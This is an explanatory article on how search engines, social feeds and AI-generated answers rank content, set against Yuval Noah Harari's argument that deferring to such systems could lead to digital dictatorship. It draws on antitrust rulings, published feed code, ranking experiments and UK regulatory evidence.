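# Algorithmic ranking, authority passing from people to software, and the argument over digital dictatorship

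## What ranking systems are, and the argument that they lead to digital dictatorship

A ranking system is software that scores every item in a collection and shows the items in order of score. Search engines rank web pages, social media platforms rank posts, online shops rank products, and many employers use software to rank job applicants. Nobody can read the whole web or interview every applicant, so some kind of ranking is hard to avoid. Since 2016 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that people are handing over to software authority they used to keep for themselves, and that this could end in what he calls digital dictatorship.

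When someone types "eagles" into Google, the search engine scores the matching pages from a collection it has already gathered and lists them. It gathers pages using spiders, programs that follow links from page to page. The scores are based on signals, which are measured properties of an item, a user or a query, such as the number of other pages that link to a page, or the searcher's known interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics*, an entry by Tavani and Zimmer (2025), uses this query to show how much signals about the user can matter. A searcher whose profile suggests an interest in biology may get the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, at the top. A sports fan near Philadelphia may get the city's football team, and a rock listener may get the band. For some queries, Google and Microsoft's Bing now also give a generated answer, which is text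 written by an AI model, above the list of links or in place of it.

A social media feed works without a query. It uses a feed algorithm, a ranking system that selects and orders posts for each user. When someone opens Facebook, the algorithm scores the posts it could show and displays the highest-scoring ones. Two neighbours who follow the same accounts can therefore see different posts in a different order, and neither sees the posts the algorithm left out.

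Ranking systems also rank people, such as job applicants. Harari describes such a case in an interview, Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*. A person applies to a big corporation, software processes her application, and the corporation turns her down. When she asks why, the company answers, "Because the algorithm said no," but it does not know the reason for the algorithm's decision. If its staff could judge applicants well themselves, they would not need the software. Harari adds that she is more alone than people who suffered discrimination as members of a group. Something in her data, and perhaps in nobody else's, put her low in the list, so she has no one to start a political movement with.

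Someone searching the web can ignore the list of links, but a job applicant can't ignore the software that screens applications, because her rank settles whether a human ever reads hers. An epistemic authority is a source whose word people take as a reason to believe something. A practical authority is a person or body whose decision others treat as settling what they must do. A search engine may have epistemic authority, while a job screen, or the employer who relies on it, may have practical authority. To defer to a source is to accept its judgment instead of judging the matter oneself. Influence is broader than authority because it includes any way of changing what someone believes or does, with or without a right to decide for them, so an advertisement can have influence without authority.

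### Early worries about search engines

In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over the people searching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage, in which they called this bias especially insidious because even experts find it very difficult to evaluate a search engine.

A year later, Introna and Nissenbaum (1999) made a more general argument about politics. In *Sustaining the Public Good Vision of the Internet*, they doubted that the market could correct the politics of search engines. The better-known version is a 2000 article, republished in a collection as *Shaping the web* (2007). They argued that search engines systematically give prominence to some sites and leave out others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and that this narrows what the web can do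 for society. They thought it also ran against the ideals that had first won the web support.

Much of this was due to the scarcity of good places, since most engines showed ten results on the first page. Introna and Nissenbaum feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm the other voices, according to *Searching Web Equality*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly. *Does Google shape what we know?* explains that, because they regarded the web as a public good, they did not think competition between search engines would necessarily give people access to less visible sites. They asked for full disclosure of the ranking rules and for search mechanisms that treat sites more equally. *The Politics of Search* (2010), a retrospective, credits their article with introducing scholars to the political side of search engines. By 2005 the philosopher Lawrence Hinman had written that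 to be is to be indexed on Google, adapting Berkeley's formula that to be is to be perceived.

Introna and Nissenbaum were concerned with which sites reach an audience, while Harari is more concerned with the people in that audience and the institutions that depend on their judgment.

### Harari's argument from 2016 to 2024

Harari began with a story about where authority comes from, which he tells in three stages in the interview with Noema. Authority once came from heaven to popes and kings. In the last two or three centuries it moved to people's feelings, so that voters' emotions decided politics and customers' emotions decided the market. Now it is moving to whoever holds data and can analyse it. His book *Homo Deus* (2016) calls the creed that goes with this last stage "dataism". His Financial Times essay that August, quoted in ArtsJournal's *In the Church of Big Data* (2016), compared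 dataism with the religions that had legitimised divine authority and the humanism that had legitimised human authority.

Harari (2016) had already described the political conclusion in *The Rise of Data Religion*, the abstract of a lecture at Cambridge. Dataists expected that, with enough biometric data and computing power, an external algorithm could understand people better than they understand themselves. Authority would then shift to algorithms, and democratic elections and free markets would become as obsolete as "rain dances and flint knives". Harari was describing a faith and did not say that he shared it. He told his interviewer there was a good chance that the algorithms' supposed answers to everything would prove a myth and that people would hand over authority anyway. The argument therefore depends on people trusting the software, whether or not it deserves their trust.

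*21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) brought the argument closer to current politics. In a passage that appears in Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*, Harari expects biotechnology and information technology to merge and produce algorithms that can monitor and understand a person's feelings better than the person can. He gave an everyday example in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, saying that after a couple of years of following Google Maps, people no longer know their own city. In theory they can still take another street, but in practice the decision has passed to the app.

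Harari's fullest short statement of the argument is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic adapted from the same book. He argues that liberal democracy succeeded in the twentieth century because of technological conditions that may not last. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy distributes information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With the technology of the time, no central office could process everything fast enough and decide well, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet economy lagged so far behind the American one. AI might make centralization an advantage, since machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than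 one that had partial records on a million. He thinks a government that made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records would gain an immense lead in medical research.

The same data make people easier to watch. Harari writes that Israeli security forces in the occupied West Bank monitor Palestinians with cameras, drones, spy software and algorithms, and so need surprisingly few soldiers. In October 2017 Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer who had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!", because Facebook's software had mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them". They released him once they saw the mistake. Harari also imagines a future North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that detects anger at a portrait of the leader.

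He thinks a country could also become a digital dictatorship while keeping its elections, with the public controlling less and less. Democratic politics turns into a puppet show, he argues, once somebody, "whether in San Francisco or Beijing or Moscow", can manipulate people's feelings reliably, cheaply and at scale.

Harari writes that within two decades, billions of people have come to entrust Google's search algorithm with finding relevant and trustworthy information, and that the more they rely on it, the less able they are to find things out independently. "Already today," he writes, "'truth' is defined by the top results of a Google search." People already let Netflix choose their films and Spotify their music, and he sees no reason why they should stop there. He thinks AI may one day make better decisions than they do about what to study, where to work and whom to marry. Liberal democracy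 and free markets are both based on a view of the individual as someone who constantly makes choices. If people leave those choices to AI, he argues, elections and markets "might cease to make sense".

The essay also warns that automation might create a "useless class" whose members lose their political power along with their economic value. This worry is about labour markets, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

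In *Nexus* (2024), Harari extends his argument from advice to decisions, pointing out that computers already help determine who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence. In 2018 he had called AI a tool that would probably always obey its masters, but he now calls it an agent, and so he warns that a totalitarian network of this century might have no human dictator at its head. The book also applies the argument to relations between countries. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, highlights his idea of "data colonialism", in which control of data gives the kind of power over the world that railways and steamships gave in the nineteenth century. Harari is more doubtful in *Nexus* than in the essay about how much dictators themselves stand to gain from AI.

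### Six premises and two routes

Harari writes for a general public and does not set his argument out step by step. Put in order, with the older worry about search engines folded in, it has six premises:

1. A few ranking systems select much of what people see and, with it, which businesses, works and applicants succeed.
2. People defer to these systems, and by deferring they lose the ability to decide on their own.
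3. Whoever controls the systems can steer what people believe and choose.
4. Elections and markets then lose their point.
5. AI makes it more efficient to process information centrally than to disperse the work among many people and institutions.
6. A few firms or governments control the systems and the data, and existing checks do not disperse that control.

The argument's conclusion is that ranking systems lead to digital dictatorship, which is unchecked rule based on central control of data and automated decisions. The ruler could be a state, a firm or, according to *Nexus*, the systems themselves.

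Some of the premises contain more than one claim. Premise 2 says both that people habitually rely on software and that they lose the ability to do without it. People could use a search engine every day without losing that ability, and Harari uses his example of the city that nobody knows any more to make the loss plausible. In premise 3 he has two sources of power in mind, choosing what people see and knowing the particular person. He illustrates the second in the interview with Nautilus. A manipulator finds out that one voter is biased against immigrants and shows him an invented story about a crime by immigrants. The voter's neighbour thinks that everyone who opposes immigration is a fascist, so the manipulator shows her a story about right-wing fanatics who kill immigrants, and each of them believes the story that fits their views.

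Premise 4 depends on the purpose of elections and markets. Like independent courts and a free press, they are liberal institutions that rely on many people judging and choosing for themselves. A vote can stop being the voter's own because somebody exploited her fears, or because she asked a machine whom to vote for and followed its advice, even if nobody intended to manipulate her.

In support of premise 6, Harari points to the race for data, which Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent were leading in 2018. He writes that people give away their data in exchange for free email and funny cat videos, and that if they later want to stop, they may depend on the network for their decisions and even their health. He is not reassured by the idea of nationalising the data, which would curb the corporations but give governments the same power.

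Premises 1 to 4 and 6 form one line of argument, and premise 5 is separate from it. The five premises describe a democracy that fails from within. Its citizens see what a few systems select and defer to it, those who control the systems steer the citizens, and elections continue but decide little. Premise 6 makes this a dictatorship. Without it, the first four premises would describe a society with no ruler, possibly a bad one, in which many rival systems pulled people in different directions.

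Premise 5 gives a separate reason to expect democracy to decline, which is that dictatorships would outperform democracies in science, economic growth and administration by concentrating their data. This could happen even if people in democracies never deferred to a search engine and nobody manipulated voters. The argument also assumes that the more efficient system tends to spread. Harari bases this assumption on the twentieth century, when, on his account, liberal democracies outcompeted other states and won people over with rising affluence. Ranking systems are central to the argument from premises 1 to 4, but premise 5 would matter just as much without search engines or feeds.

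Either route can therefore fail without the other failing. If rankings hardly move anyone's vote, premise 3 would be in doubt, and so would the hollowing-out of democracy, but a dictator's central database might still work. If AI helps central planners no more than earlier technology did, premise 5 would fall, but a democracy could still decay while it continued to hold elections. Harari's essay ends with two pieces of advice that fit the two routes. He wants to prevent too much data from collecting in too few hands, and to find ways to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralised processing.

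## How search engines and feeds decide the order

In Harari's story about the job applicant, the company tells her that the algorithm said no. People often talk about search results and feeds this way too, as if the software decides by itself. Whether they are right matters to his argument because premise 3 is about whoever controls a ranking system, and if they are right, it is hard to say who that is.

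Google is one of the best-documented cases. When the US government and most states sued the company over its dominance in search, its engineers had to testify about how the search engine works. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, gives what its heading calls a "Greatly Simplified" account of the main steps. The court's second ruling, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), describes some of the signals in more detail because it settled which data Google must share with rivals.

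### From the web to ten links

One Google executive gave the court the example of someone who searches for a vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets. Google does much of the work for this search before anyone types it. Its spiders start from a list of websites and copy the pages they reach. They revisit pages because pages change, and they return to popular sites such as The New York Times more often than to sites with few visitors. Google organises the copies into an index, a database of the pages it can return. A vacuum cleaner review that is missing from the index will almost certainly not appear in the results, however good it is.

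Google also scores the pages it crawls and tries to exclude from its index those it thinks have no value to users, such as pages full of spam or pornography. People at Google chose this policy, and software applies it to each page. Google uses data on past queries to learn which subjects the index has to cover.

Once the query arrives, Google has to work out what the searcher wants. It corrects spelling mistakes and adds synonyms, and its language software has to determine whether the person is looking for a vacuum cleaner, an apartment or a pet. One signal supplies words that should appear prominently on a relevant page. Google trains it on about 13 months of user data, from which it can learn associations, such as "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" with "White House", that engineers would otherwise have to enter by hand.

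Google then retrieves candidates and ranks them in several rounds. According to a diagram from the trial, there are roughly trillions of sources, of which the index covers hundreds of billions. A query retrieves tens of thousands, and Google scores several hundred of those in detail. About ten reach the first page. A page can drop out in any of the earlier rounds, before it gets a final score.

The detailed scoring uses different kinds of signals. Some are simple counts, such as how often people clicked a page after a particular query. Google combines signals in layers, ending with a few "top-level" signals that produce the page's final score. One top-level signal measures a page's quality and another its popularity. Two court exhibits suggest that the popularity signal uses visits recorded by Google's browser, Chrome, and the number of links between pages, but the U.S. District Court for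 the District of Columbia thought there was too little evidence to say how much user data goes into it.

Companies also choose which facts about the searcher to use in the score. Google logs the searcher's IP address, which gives an approximate location, and adapts results to that location. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that advertises its privacy, uses the location for one search and then discards it. Its founder, Gabriel Weinberg, testified that if his company receives a hundred searches for cat pictures, it does not know whether they came from one person or a hundred.

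Google regards about a fifth of its queries as commercial, presumably including the one about vacuum cleaners, and often puts advertisements above the ranked links for these queries. Sellers bid for the advertising places in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. A manufacturer can therefore pay to appear at the top of the page, under the label "sponsored", without changing the order of the unpaid links below.

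### PageRank and its smaller part today

Popular explanations of Google often start with PageRank, the method that Brin and Page introduced in 1998 for scoring pages by their links. A link from one page to another counts as a recommendation, and a recommendation is worth more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. In its common form the formula is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …]

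PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages. The pages q₁, q₂ and so on link to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. The formula models a person surfing the web who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to any page at random. A page's PageRank is the share of time this surfer spends on it in the long run.

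Suppose that the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The first part of the formula gives each page 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the rest comes from links:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

Substituting the second equation into the third gives C = 0.0925 + 0.78625 × A. Substituting that into the first gives A as about 0.388, which makes B about 0.215 and C about 0.397. Google has billions of pages, too many to solve by hand, but a computer can start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

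C comes first because two pages link to it. A and B would tie on a simple count of links, since each has one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as high. C, the top page, links only to A and so gives it all the score it can pass on, while B gets only half of what A can pass on.

Even in this small example, the ranking depends on both people's choices and data. Brin and Page chose to treat a link as a recommendation, and they chose the damping factor. The links came from people who wrote web pages and mostly weren't thinking about how the web would be ranked.

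Google still uses PageRank to rank results, but its role has shrunk. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called it a key quality signal and an early innovation that had set Google apart from its competitors. An internal document describes it as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds into the quality score. Quality is only one of the top-level signals, so PageRank now affects ranking indirectly, as one part of that score. The court gives no figure for PageRank's weight, so it is unclear from the record how much an additional link still helps.

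The description in that document also differs from the formula above. The formula starts by treating all pages alike, whereas measuring distance from known good sources requires someone, or some earlier calculation, to have chosen those sources. The court does not explain how Google chooses them. Any human judgment in that choice would be important, because a page's score would depend on its distance from the chosen sources.

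### Clicks, raters and tests

Google learned early that it could use searchers' behaviour to judge pages. An internal document reads, "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." The company records which results people click, whether and how quickly they return to the results page, and how long the pointer hovers over a link. Suppose many people who search for a vacuum cleaner for pet hair click the first result and return within seconds, but click the third and stay. Google can take this as evidence that the third page answers the question better.

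Navboost, the signal that stores much of this evidence, matches queries with the pages people clicked after entering them. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it "just a giant table". Google trains it on 13 months of clicks. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it would take Bing more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google does in that time. But clicks are imperfect evidence of quality, because people can only click what the search engine has shown them.

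People at Google chose the 13-month window for Navboost, which was trained on 18 months of data until 2017. In a separate decision, the company chose to keep each user's search history for 18 months by default. It wanted more than a year so that the data would cover every season. An employee testified that 13 months "felt like a really weird number" and that 18 felt a little better. The court called the choice largely arbitrary.

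A table of past clicks is little use for a query that hardly anyone has typed before. Google receives far more of these rare queries than its rivals do. When the plaintiffs' economist, Michael Whinston, compared 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google and Bing, 93% had appeared only on Google. Google's data also has gaps, and since 2015 the company has increasingly used AI models to fill them. These models learn patterns of language, so they can connect a new query to pages that people found useful after similar queries. One of them, RankEmbed, needs only a hundredth of the data that Google used for earlier ranking models, yet it gives better results and has particularly helped with rare queries.

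These models have not replaced Navboost. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that deep-learning systems are much harder to understand and that Google wants to keep infrastructure it understands. He said the company had not turned its ranking over to them and still exercised "a modicum of control over what is happening". That is a modest claim from a Google witness, who had no obvious reason to understate how well the company understands its own product.

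#### What the raters do

Google also employs human raters to compare and score results. It uses their scores to calculate a measure of search quality that it calls IS, and to compare itself with competitors such as Bing and DuckDuckGo. Google publishes guidelines for the raters on what counts as a good result. People therefore define what Google means by quality, at least for this purpose, and the raters apply that definition to examples.

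Google trains its RankEmbed model on the raters' scores and on search logs, so the raters' judgments can affect the order of results even though they don't review every search. If Google changed the guidelines so that raters gave more credit to recent reviews of vacuum cleaners, for example, a model retrained on the new scores could move recent reviews up for millions of queries that no rater had seen.

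Google can also test a change on real searches. In a 2020 experiment, it deliberately made its results worse for about three months. Quality fell by one IS point, twice the loss Google would expect from removing all of Wikipedia from its index, but search revenue fell by less than 1%. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Google could let quality decline significantly without losing much revenue, although Nayak cautioned that a larger decline might drive more people away. The experiment suggests that Google's managers have a good deal of freedom, despite competition, to decide how good the results should be. Small search engines have less opportunity to run such tests, and Weinberg testified that DuckDuckGo lacked the scale to experiment as much as it wanted.

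Most of these decisions concern rules for all pages, but Google's staff can also decide to penalise a particular site, for instance because it bought links to raise its score. This penalty, which Google calls a manual action, can push the site down the results or remove it.

### How a feed scores posts

A feed algorithm has no query, so it has to predict what the user will respond to. X, formerly Twitter, has published code that shows how its "For You" feed does this. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that X would release the code within a week and then again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the first release followed on 20 January. According to X's release notes (2026), an update dated 15 May added a version of the ranking pipeline that outsiders can run from beginning to end, and new components for analysing content, finding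 posts and handling advertisements.

The basic method is the same in both releases. The software first collects candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then predicts how likely this user is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it or replying to it. X built the model from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's AI company xAI. Finally the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

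score = weight of a like × probability of a like + weight of a reply × probability of a reply + …

Actions that suggest annoyance, such as blocking the author, can have negative weights, so a post loses points if the user seems likely to take them.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post 1 and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 5% chance of liking post 2 and a 4% chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, post 1 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and post 2 scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so post 2 ranks first. If both actions count 1, post 1 ranks first, by 0.11 to 0.09.

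The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. The order depends on whether a reply is worth more than about 1.67 likes, the value at which the two posts tie. X can estimate from data how likely a reply is, but it can't work out how much a reply ought to count unless someone has already decided what the feed is for. X might run experiments to find the weights that keep people on the platform longest, but someone would still have chosen time on the platform as the goal.

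The older Twitter system gives an idea of how much weights can differ. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a Substack post about the January release, a leaked file gave a weight of about −369 to a user reporting a post and +75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. If those figures are right, a 1% chance of a report lowered a post's score by 3.69 points, and offsetting that took almost a 5% chance of such a reply. The figures are second-hand and concern the old system, so they don't show what weights X uses now.

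The same article quotes X's claim to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a signal designed by a programmer, such as a score for how often two users interact. The new model is supposed to learn such patterns from users' past behaviour, which would make its predictions depend much more on data than before. But people at X still choose which actions to predict and where the candidates come from, and the weights remain. They could have trained the model to predict whether a user will be glad the next day to have read a post. That is harder to measure than a like, which is one reason to expect platforms to prefer likes, but it would probably produce a different feed.

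Google and X have made different choices about how much to leave to learned models, and the technology did not require either choice. Google keeps older signals partly because its engineers can understand them, while X says it has removed its hand-made signals.

### When an answer replaces the list

Google introduced AI Overviews, its generated answers, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google uses a large language model to summarise search results, and some of the sources appear as links. A large language model is an AI model that produces text by predicting the next word or part of a word. AI Overviews do not appear for every query. A Google witness testified that they appear when the company thinks the information is of high quality and adds something to the page, which is another standard that people set and software applies.

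A language model could also answer from its training data alone, as early chatbots did. It would then have no information about a vacuum cleaner released after its training, and it would be more likely to give a made-up answer. Companies reduce both problems by "grounding" the answer in search results. In rough outline, the software turns the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine, and passes material from the results to the language model with an instruction to use it. The model then writes the answer, often with links to some of the sources.

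Ranking still determines which sources the model gets. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, uses Bing's ranking to select and order the sources it cites. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which applies signals from RankEmbed and returns a shorter ranked list. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but the court found that its results are of lower quality. A chatbot's answer may therefore draw on different sources from those on Google's first page.

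After this selection, the model combines the sources into one text, a step that a list of links does not have. Suppose the model receives ten reviews, six recommending one vacuum cleaner and four recommending another because the first is too loud for a small apartment. A list puts the reviews in order and leaves the searcher to notice that they disagree. A generated answer might report the disagreement, go with the majority, or recommend the quieter machine because the searcher mentioned an apartment. A reader who doesn't open the sources can't see how much each contributed or what the answer left out. The answer may also contain a claim that appears in none of the ten reviews, since grounding reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

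People shape this second step too, though less directly than when they set a weight in a feed. After training its Gemini models on text from the web, Google trains them further for use in search, including a stage that teaches them to write in the format AI Overviews needs. The company uses search data for this, but the plaintiffs never established what kind or how much. Engineers can choose the training examples and instructions, then check the answers and adjust. But they can't change a single number to make the model count the ninth review twice as much as the tenth.

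Google moved further in this direction in May 2026. PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) describes changes including a new default AI model and the first redesign of the search box in more than 25 years. By Google's count, more than a billion people a month were using AI Mode, which lets them ask follow-up questions as they would in a chatbot. Google did not make AI Mode the default, but users can go straight from a question to a results page with an AI Overview and on to AI Mode, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). A search specialist quoted in PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) tried this and found she did not have to click on any of the websites.

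Google also announced information agents, programs that keep watching a topic after a user asks about it once. They go through news sites, blogs and social media posts and send the user one combined update. In an ordinary search the user decides when to look, but an information agent has to select which developments are worth a message, and a user who hears nothing will usually not know what it passed over. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes a further step towards acting for the user. Someone who wants a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, with food served late, can enter these conditions and get current prices and booking links. For some services, such as home repair, Google offers to phone businesses for the user.

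The user still makes the final choice, both with the booking and with the links under a generated answer. But she sees fewer options, and the software has done more of the comparing before she sees them.

### How far "the algorithm decides" is accurate

"The algorithm decides" is a fair description of the individual case. Staff at Google and X don't order the vacuum cleaner reviews for a particular searcher or pick the posts for a particular user, because there are far too many searches and users. With deep-learning models, they may also be unable to explain why one page ranked above another. The company in Harari's story could therefore be telling the truth when it says that it does not know why the software rejected the applicant.

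Saying that the algorithm decided is misleading as an explanation of why software ranks one kind of thing above another. A government sets income tax rates, and if a computer then calculates each person's bill, nobody says that the computer decided how heavily to tax the rich. People make the same kind of decision when they change the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, exclude spam, or tell raters what a good result looks like. An employer who says that the algorithm rejected someone has also made such decisions, or has bought software from a firm that made them.

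Users also help decide the order. Web authors supplied the links for PageRank, searchers supply the clicks for Navboost, and people who like and reply to posts supply the data for X's predictions. Google can decide how much clicks count but not what people click. X can be fairly confident that changing a weight will produce more posts that attract replies, but it can't foresee which posts those will be or what opinions they will express. For the most part, then, the people in charge of a ranking system can reliably control which kinds of item do well, but they have much less control over a particular item unless they step in by hand, as Google does with its penalties.

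## How a high rank produces success

If a review of vacuum cleaners moves from tenth place on Google's first page to first, many more people will read it, even if its text stays the same. Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose higher-placed items regardless of their quality. Brian Dean of Backlinko, a search marketing website, measured clicks by rank in *We Analyzed 4 Million Google Search Results* (2022), before Google introduced AI Overviews. Searchers clicked the first result 27.6% of the times it appeared, the second 15.8%, the third 11.0% and the tenth 2.4%. Fewer than 1% clicked anything on the second page.

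Some of this difference must come from quality, since Google tries to put the best pages first. To separate quality from position, Pan and colleagues (2007) reversed Google's results for some of the searches students made in their study, *In Google We Trust*. The students still tended to choose links near the top, even when the summaries under those links fitted the query less well. They looked at the reversed lists more carefully but found what they needed less often.

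Experts show the same bias. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, used to announce its new papers in a weekly email to more than 23,000 people, in an order that was effectively random. Feenberg and colleagues (2017) found in *It's Good to Be First* that people were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top. Many of the readers could judge an economics paper well, but they had to decide which papers to open before they could judge them.

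### How clicks and rank reinforce each other

Clicks also affect later rankings, for instance through Google's Navboost signal. A page near the top gets more clicks, which can keep it near the top.

If two equally good reviews are in first and second place and get the average click shares for those places, 27.6% and 15.8%, the top review gets about 1.75 times as many clicks. A ranking system that only counted clicks would treat it as the better review and leave it in first place. Engineers can correct for this by comparing each page's clicks with the usual number for its position. If the second review got clicks 20% of the time, that would be 1.27 times the usual rate for second place, and the system could move it up.

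The correction doesn't help a review on the fifth page, because the review gets hardly any clicks to correct. The system could find out whether people like it by showing it near the top to a few searchers. But some pages tested this way would be bad, and the searchers who were shown them would get worse results. A company that cares mainly about today's searches has a reason to test few unknown pages.

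### The Music Lab experiment

It is hard to tell whether a real hit succeeded because it was good or because it got ahead early, since nobody can rerun history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to repeat a small part of it several times in their Music Lab experiment, published as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

The experimenters recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The choices of the people who saw no counts measured each song's quality, or at least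 how much this audience liked it.

In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In another, they appeared in a single column from most to least downloaded, which made the list a ranking system with downloads as its only signal. Visible counts increased the gap between popular and unpopular songs, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were larger when the songs were in order of popularity.

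Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. In a 2007 New York Times article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had about a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five, compared with about 10% by pure chance.

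Salganik and Watts (2008) then tested the effect of falsifying the ranking. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity list so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real as new participants followed it. The very best songs eventually recovered, though, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. A company that puts poor items at the top can therefore make some of them succeed, but it may lose business.

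The songs were free and unknown, and participants could sample them in a few minutes, so the results may not carry over to markets where people know the products or spend a lot of money. Experiments on real platforms have found related effects. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a single false positive vote. These comments ended with scores about 25% higher on average. When they added a false negative vote instead, other users corrected it.

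Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. Visitors were more likely to click a hotel that was higher in the list, but once they had clicked, its position did not affect whether they booked. Rank therefore mainly affected which hotels people considered, and they used other information to choose among those. A news site funded by advertising, unlike a hotel, earns money from the visit itself, so if rank determines whether people click, it determines most of what the site needs from a search engine.

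### What businesses told the UK regulator

Businesses told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority how they depend on Google's ranking, and its *Consultation* (2026) on a proposed fair ranking rule includes their evidence. Google made more than 4,500 changes to Search in 2023. One specialised search company said that a complex ranking change could take its staff 500 to 1,000 hours or more to deal with. A publisher spends about £100,000 a year on outside tools to understand how Google ranks pages and employs a significant number of people to respond when its pages fall.

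The largest reported loss came after Google tightened its policy against what it calls site reputation abuse in November 2024. The policy covers, for example, a coupon company that puts its pages on a newspaper's website because Google already ranks the newspaper highly. One coupon provider told the CMA that it had lost more than 80% of its UK turnover, and a publisher estimated its own loss at over £1 million a year. The policy did not affect coupon companies that kept their pages on their own sites.

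Sellers of sexual wellness products complained that SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, restricted results from specialist shops but not from Amazon or Boots, which sold the same or similar products. They said their traffic and sales had fallen by up to 20% since October 2021. Lovehoney, one of these sellers, estimated that it had spent more than £140,000 trying to resolve the problem.

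These claims come from companies that wanted the CMA to act, and companies that gained from the same changes had less reason to write in. The coupon provider may have lost turnover because it had relied on other websites' reputations, a practice Google wanted to stop. Even so, a business that can lose four fifths of its turnover after one Google policy change depends heavily on Google.

The evidence that Google uses this power unfairly is weaker. Some publishers suspected that Google had promoted Reddit, a discussion site, because of a data deal the two companies signed in February 2024. The CMA cites an estimate that Reddit rose from the 78th most visible site in the US to the third after Google changed its ranking. But Google had already announced in November 2023 that it would give more prominence to content written by users. The CMA saw no direct evidence that individual rankings were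 unfair, though it had not audited Google's systems. It did find that suspicion alone influenced publishers, one of which said it was cautious in commercial negotiations with Google because it did not know what might affect its ranking.

The CMA imposed the rule in June 2026. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports Google's reply that the company has a strong incentive to deal with valid complaints, and that the CMA had produced no evidence that Google's existing procedures were inadequate.

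### What generated answers do to websites

Google can also reduce a page's readership without lowering its rank, by answering the query above the links. Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured this in a two-week randomised field experiment with about 1,000 users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a separate audit, cites their result as 38% fewer clicks on ordinary results and 33% more searches that ended without a click. Users were no more satisfied when they had the overviews. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, an opinion article by an advocate for publishers, rounds the loss to 40% and argues that it destroys Google's main defence.

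*Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes an update to the experiment, in which visitors who came from searches with and without overviews did not differ measurably in how long they stayed or how often they returned to Google. If the lost clicks had come from people who would have left the page at once, the remaining visitors should have stayed longer and returned to Google less often on average.

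In another experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,100 people's searches for a week using a browser extension. The extension hid AI Overviews from one group and sent another group's searches to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, while a third group used Google normally. According to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, hiding the overviews increased clicks to websites without any detectable harm to the search experience. People in the AI Mode group clicked on websites less and were less satisfied, and more of them also used a rival search engine.

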